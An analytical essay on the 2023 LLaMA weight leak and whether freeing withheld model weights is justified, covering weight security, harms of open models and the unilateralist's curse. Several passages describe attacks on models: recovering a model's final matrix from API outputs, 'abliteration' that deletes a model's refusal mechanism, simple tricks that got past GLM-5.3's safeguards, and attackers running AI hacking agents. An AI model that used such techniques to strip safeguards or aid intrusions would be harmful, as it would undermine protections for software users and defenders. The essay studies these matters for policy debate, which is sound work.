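The weights of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have apparently never become public. This is weaker evidence of good security than it seems, because a government that stole the weights would have no reason to publish them.

Most of the precautions are ones that large companies take with any valuable secret. They keep few copies of the weights, encrypt them, limit which employees can reach them and may require a second person to approve access. Customers who want to run the model in their own cloud account get a connection to it, but not the file that Mistral's customer had. In a 2024 report, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, including bribing staff and breaking into suppliers, and judged that no company could yet reliably stop the most capable states.

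Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had limited how fast data could leave the systems where it keeps its model weights, a precaution that relies on their large size. A thief could copy a 1,500-gigabyte model in under two hours at 220 megabytes a second, the best speed Shawn Presser got from Meta's servers. At one megabyte a second, the copy would take more than 17 days, giving security staff time to notice. Such a limit hardly affects ordinary use, because a page of text is only a few kilobytes.

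People can also learn something about the weights from a model's answers. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. There may be 50,000 tokens, but each set of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns of that matrix. Anyone who collects more than *h* sets of scores can work out how many are independent, which reveals *h*, and can then reconstruct the matrix, apart from the choice of coordinates. In 2024 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities did this to two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20 in fees. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. The attack recovers only the final matrix, so anyone who wanted the rest of the model would still need the file.

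## Is it right to free withheld weights? The arguments and the record of harm

Companies guard weights because they cannot recall a copy, but that doesn't settle whether making the weights public is wrong. Shawn Presser is one of the few people who both helped spread LLaMA and gave reasons under his own name.

In the notes on his download program, which he posted as shawwn, Presser wrote that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He added that his opinion hardly mattered, because the torrent would stay available and determined people could get the files without him. Some people were already calling the leak dangerous. People had said the same about the full GPT-2 in 2019, and four years later hardly anyone cared about it. He doubted that LLaMA would do wide-scale harm. Critics of open release often ask whether random people should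 experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, and Presser answered, "No, but we're not there yet." He thought AI might become dangerous at some point in the next ten years.

On 6 March he defended the leak at greater length to The Verge, in the interview he posted as shawwn. He said it was hard to use a language model for evil because that takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend not to have. He could imagine a program that phoned grandmothers all day to trick them out of their bank details, but he also imagined a tireless personal teacher for every child. He thought the gains would outweigh the harm by at least ten to one, though he gave no calculation for that ratio. He expected that within a year or two people would have a chatbot as polished as ChatGPT that was "all yours, rather than one company's".

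### The case in five steps

Presser never set these reasons out as a formal argument. Combined with what earlier hackers had said about copying and ownership, they make one:

1. Access to a model's weights is valuable to people who don't have it.
2. Copying the weights leaves the developer with everything it had before.
3. The developer has only a weak claim to keep other people out.
4. Publishing the weights will do little harm compared with the good it does.
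5. When all of this is true, anyone who is able to publish the weights may do so without asking.

A person can accept the first four statements and reject the fifth on the grounds that having the file should not give someone the right to decide.

How much of the argument someone needs depends on what they did. An approved applicant who leaked LLaMA needs all five steps, because they broke an agreement with Meta and ended the company's control of the file. Presser, who mirrored files that had already leaked, had promised Meta nothing. Someone who downloaded a copy and ran it at home changed almost nothing for anyone else, and needs to show little more than that their own use was harmless. Downloading by torrent is a partial exception, because it also helps spread the file.

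Presser's point that the files were already out is a good answer to anyone who blames him for freeing LLaMA, but it also limits the credit he can take. If the mirror made no difference, it did no good. Yet he was pleased that thousands of people had probably used it, so he clearly thought it had done some good. He most helped people who would not have bothered with a slow torrent. By his own account, bad actors lack time and dedication, so a one-command download would have helped some of them too.

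### What access is worth

Few people dispute that access to weights is useful. Within days of the leak, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed its possible effects in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, a post on AI as Normal Technology. In an answer they added to the post, they wrote that many research questions require the weights, including whether a language model builds an internal picture of the world and some questions about bias and safety.

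But Meta was already giving LLaMA to researchers. The leak extended access to people whom Meta had refused or who would never have applied, such as the hobbyists who got it running on laptops and phones. It helped careful academics less. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter article from March 2023, points out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's licence. The Stanford team, for example, held back Alpaca's weights while it waited for Meta's answer.

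### What copying takes

Aaron Swartz denied that sharing knowledge was theft, and the second step relies on the same intuition. Meta, for instance, still had LLaMA after the leak. In *Abundance, Rights, and Interests*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma (2005) examines the broader claim that intellectual property is illegitimate because everyone can use an intellectual object at once, so it is never scarce. He finds this reasoning faulty because a lack of scarcity does not by itself show that protection is illegitimate.

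An ordinary case supports him. If somebody photographs the pages of a diary and leaves the diary in its drawer, the writer still has a complaint. A person may want to restrict access for privacy, to earn a living from the work, or because the contents are dangerous, and these reasons can apply even when copying uses nothing up. Privacy has little to do with model weights, but the other two reasons might apply, so the second step, though true, proves very little.

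The argument that people need to earn a living from their work extends beyond the person whose work is copied. The law professor Jonathan Barnett argued in 2025, according to the Cato Institute, that free or cheap access to innovations has obvious short-term appeal, but that weakening intellectual property rights threatens innovation and competition in the long run. LLaMA is a poor example of this, because Meta wasn't selling the model and spent far more on the successors that it gave away. NovelAI had more to lose, because its customers paid for the image generator that intruders took. A handful of leaks can't test Barnett's argument, because his worry is about what would happen if copying became routine.

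### The leaker's promise

Meta's copyright in the weights was doubtful at best. That helps Presser more than the leaker, because a promise can be binding even if nobody owns what it covers. A doctor who has agreed to keep a diagnosis secret wrongs the patient by posting it online, even though nobody owns the diagnosis. Meta gave recipients LLaMA on the condition that they not pass it on. One of them either broke that condition by sharing the weights or gave the download link to somebody who shared them.

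Breaking a promise is sometimes right, usually when it prevents or exposes something much worse. Whistleblowers make this argument when they publish secret documents. Leaking the LLaMA weights exposed no wrongdoing, and Meta had already described the model and its training text in a paper. The leaker would have to argue instead that withholding the model was itself a serious wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many people in the tech community do consider it an injustice that companies hoard models, but that many were also angry at being denied "these cool toys". It is hard to tell which feeling was stronger, and nobody knows which one motivated llamanon.

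A broken promise can also hurt researchers who kept theirs, if developers stop trusting any of them. This did not happen at Meta. Fortune reported days after the leak that the company would not give up its open research practices, and with Llama 2 Meta stopped vetting researchers case by case.

Other developers may instead conclude that they should let researchers use a model only on the company's own computers. Two US senators asked Meta three months after the leak whether it had considered doing this, and Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with about 40 companies in roughly this way in 2026. This protects the weights better, but it rules out research that requires them. The loss is greatest for a model that is too dangerous to publish and therefore especially worth studying. Still, there is no evidence that the LLaMA leak led any company to restrict access in this way, and OpenAI had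 already been keeping GPT-3 on its own servers since 2020.

### What people feared in 2023

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, responded to the leak by telling people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The Verge reported that he called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea". gHacks' *Brace for impact* repeated the warning and described the problem as one for everyone who used the internet.

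Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had a less specific worry. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, he wrote that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each widely distributed model meant "rolling the dice" on somebody discovering a truly dangerous ability in it. His worry is harder to test than Ladish's, because even if there is a small risk of a very bad accident, years could pass without one.

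Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that the spam would come. Models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and they knew of no documented case of anyone using one maliciously, apart from a research study. They distinguished malicious use from careless or lazy use, such as students cheating on homework and the news site CNET publishing financial advice full of errors. Careless use was common, but it didn't depend on open models, since ChatGPT would write a student's essay too.

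Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that writing lies was already cheap. The harder task for a propagandist is getting people to read and believe the lies, and for a spammer it is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. They cited a paper claiming that Nigerian scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. They later added a correction after Jenna Burrell, who had done years of research in Nigeria, objected that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this as a good reason not to rely on the paper for scams from Nigeria. Their broader point survives, but it applies best to mass emails. They thought the biggest threat was personal conversation, which can persuade somebody much better than a form letter can.

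To their credit, they named the evidence that would change their minds. They said people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use had appeared after a few months. If criminals began to use language models for malware in real attacks, or if open models enabled more such attacks than ChatGPT did, that would count against publishing weights.

### The senators' examples

In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment among the possible harms (US Senate, 2023). The senators asked both ChatGPT and LLaMA to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money, and only LLaMA wrote it, while ChatGPT refused.

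This test shows a real difference, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse anything. It is weaker evidence of how many scams would follow, because a person can write a fake note from a son in two minutes, and researchers had already shown how to get past the filters on OpenAI's models.

The senators gave only two examples of LLaMA causing trouble. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demonstration over wrong and disturbing answers. Neither was nearly as serious as the crimes they feared. Their more serious examples involved Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make pornographic fakes of real women, and ChatGPT, a closed model that criminals had used for phishing and malware.

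In their letter, Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that full access to a model allows research and testing that closed systems do not, and that open models can keep a few corporations from dominating the field. Their main complaint was that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment even though a leak was foreseeable. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat nevertheless saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

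### What people did with LLaMA

The clearest early case of abuse may not have involved the leaked files. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, turned LLaMA 13B into a Discord chatbot. Users got it to produce hate speech and nicknamed it BasedGPT. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

Criminals started selling chatbots in the summer of 2023. That July the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, which its seller advertised for writing fraudulent emails. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, which EleutherAI had published in 2021, so it did not need LLaMA. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutions, had built a chatbot for military use on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. This could have been the original LLaMA or Llama 2, since both came in about that size. Even if the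 researchers used the original, military research institutes had other ways to get a comparable model.

By Narayanan and Kapoor's test, the fears about LLaMA itself look exaggerated. Two senators with staff and a motive to find bad cases had found a dating app and a withdrawn demonstration. But most misuse leaves no trace of which model was used. A colleague asked whether malicious users might simply be better at hiding. The reply, added to Narayanan and Kapoor's post, was that software can detect machine-written text fairly well in bulk. That may be true of posts on a public website, but nobody collects in bulk the phishing emails in people's inboxes or conversations with a scammer posing as someone's son. LLaMA probably caused some fraud that nobody has connected with it, and there is no way to say how much.

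### Open models and attackers in 2026

The evidence about later open models is more worrying. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations on attacks by AI agents, programs that let a model carry out a long series of steps by itself. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. Attackers were running hacking software, originally written to test an organisation's own defences, using "cheap, capable open models" or access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

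The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. Their activity is also conspicuous, so defenders can detect them easily for now. The agency stressed that the agents were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Three weeks earlier, however, officials had said that AI was uncovering far more flaws but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both accounts can be true, since criminals may have switched to AI tools without yet breaking into many more systems, or victims may have reported more incidents in those three weeks.

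This partly meets the condition that Narayanan and Kapoor set in 2023, since attackers are now using language models in real attacks and some of those models are open. It does not show that open models are worse than closed ones, because the illegal resellers offer access to models on companies' servers and the agency did not say how many attacks used each kind. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected capable open models to make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence.

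Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's refusals. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. People now routinely delete that part and call the resulting models "abliterated". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", a label named after the Heretic project.

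Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up another altered GLM-5.3 by the same person and one whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently.

The figure of 6,500 models measures supply and doesn't show how many people used one in an attack. People also have innocent reasons to want a model that never refuses, such as writing crime fiction or testing their own network. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but distinguished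 that from offering the finished product to everyone. Presser's mirror raised the same issue in 2023.

### What would have happened without the leak

None of these 2026 attacks can be traced directly to the 4chan torrent. The open models Stokel-Walker names come from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which trained and published them on purpose. The indirect links are weak too. The leak probably made it easier for Meta to publish Llama 2 and gave programmers a reason to write llama.cpp, which people now use for many kinds of models. But the Tsinghua University group that Z.ai grew out of was already sharing a large model's weights with applicants in 2022, before LLaMA existed.

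A reasonable guess is that the leak gave hobbyists wide access to a model this good a few months early, perhaps as much as a year. The first unfinished version of OpenLLaMA came out eight weeks after the 4chan post, and Llama 2 came out after four and a half months. Both might have taken longer if the leak hadn't shown how many people wanted such a model.

That makes the leaker responsible for only a small part of any harm that open models have done since, and for an equally small part of the benefits. Anyone who argues that the leak hurt nobody because LLaMA would have become public anyway can't also credit the leak with everything people have built on open models.

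### One optimist among thousands

Even if the leak of LLaMA turned out well, the person responsible could not have known that it would. The same was true of everyone else who had the files. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, work out the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse, the problem that a forum reader praised Connor Leahy for avoiding in 2019. If each of n recipients independently leaks a file with probability p, the chance of a leak is

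P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 recipients and a one in a thousand chance for each, this comes to about 63 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues consider people who mean well. Suppose a release would do more harm than good. Each person estimates its value, with a random error that makes the estimate as likely to be too high as too low, and releases the file if the estimate is positive. Then p is the chance that one person overestimates the value by enough to make the harmful release look beneficial.

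If the harm equals one standard deviation of these errors (their typical size), p is about 16 percent, and the chance that at least one of four people releases the file is about half. If the harm is three times as large, p falls to 0.135 percent, but among a thousand people the chance that someone releases the file is still 74 percent. This can happen without anyone being selfish or foolish, because the most optimistic person decides for everybody, even though the group's average estimate would be close to the truth.

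Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not.

They suggest that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone. One way is to require a better estimate before acting, and a better one still as the number of people who could act grows. Another is to imagine a vote among everyone who could release the file, and to go ahead only if a majority would agree. A person can defer to the majority while still thinking it is wrong. Leahy did something similar with his copy of GPT-2.

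It is hard to say how such a vote on LLaMA would have gone. Meta gave the weights to about 4,000 recipients, and only one leak is known. But the others may not have leaked them because they feared the consequences or didn't care. They already had the model, so they had little to gain, and within about a week somebody else had leaked it.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a related objection about Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The principle seems to condemn him, since most of the officials who could have leaked the papers presumably thought it wrong. They answer in part that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know what the papers said. A wider vote on LLaMA could have gone either way, since it would have included hobbyists who wanted the model and people who feared more scams.

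### Vetoes and corporate power

A defender of the leak can apply the same mathematics to vetoes. If a release would be good but any one of several people can block it, the most pessimistic person decides, and the formula gives the chance of a mistaken veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. At Meta, the legal and policy teams had resisted an open release. Narayanan and Kapoor add that powerful companies have an obvious interest in exaggerating the dangers of open models, so a veto may not be an honest mistake.

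Meta's refusal covered only its own files, so it did not stop other developers from training and publishing similar models, as several did that spring. Unlike a refusal, a leak cannot be reversed. This is a reason to wait when the value of a release is in real doubt, unless people are losing something important in the meantime.

Presser's phrase about a model that belongs to its user "rather than one company's" suggests a deeper reply, which is that unless people free the weights, a few unelected executives decide who may use an important technology and on what terms. Bostrom and colleagues describe an earlier case of this reasoning. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite, so they pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. They thought this was worth the risk of helping other countries build one.

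Concentrated power is a good reason to want open models, and Blumenthal and Hawley took it seriously too, but it is a weaker reason to leak one. An anonymous person like llamanon who makes an irreversible choice for everyone is hardly more accountable than a company. The leak also gave people the use of only one model, while Meta kept the chips, staff and money to make the next. People who object to a few firms controlling AI can press for laws, fund public models or rebuild withheld ones, as EleutherAI tried to do. These options take longer, but they don't require anyone to break a promise, and people who rebuild a model learn skills they wouldn't get from downloading one.

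### When is "there"?

Presser did not claim that freeing weights would always be right. His reply about nuclear weapons implies that at some level of danger he would want people to stop, but he offered no way to recognise that level. The comparison also understates one difference, which is that readers of *The Progressive* still needed nuclear material to make a bomb, while somebody with a model's weights needs only a computer large enough to run it.

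By 2026 some models could do things that LLaMA could not, and in April Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the downloadable GLM-5.3 had similar strengths. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in one test GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

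Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people fear open ones, so its conclusions need more scrutiny than its counts. Nathan Lambert provided some of that scrutiny on 6 October. According to Blanco, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and the British warning about cheap open models came seven weeks later. Even that warning described preventable attacks on familiar weaknesses, which are far less dangerous than a nuclear weapon in a basement.

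The five months between the two models matter more for Presser's argument than either test. In that time, the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Leaking the weights in April would have given attackers the same tool while most of those flaws were still unknown. Presser's point that people will get the files anyway has little force in such a case, because a delay is valuable when defenders are using it to repair things. In March 2023 nobody was repairing anything while LLaMA stayed behind an application form, so its early release did much less harm.

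GPT-2's harmless record was some evidence about LLaMA, since both mostly wrote text that a person could have written. It is poor evidence about a model that can break into computers. Somebody who holds a withheld model therefore has to judge what that particular model can do, often before anyone has found out, and if they underestimate the danger and release it, they can't undo the release. By Presser's standard, a person with a copy of Mythos Preview in April 2026 should have kept it private.
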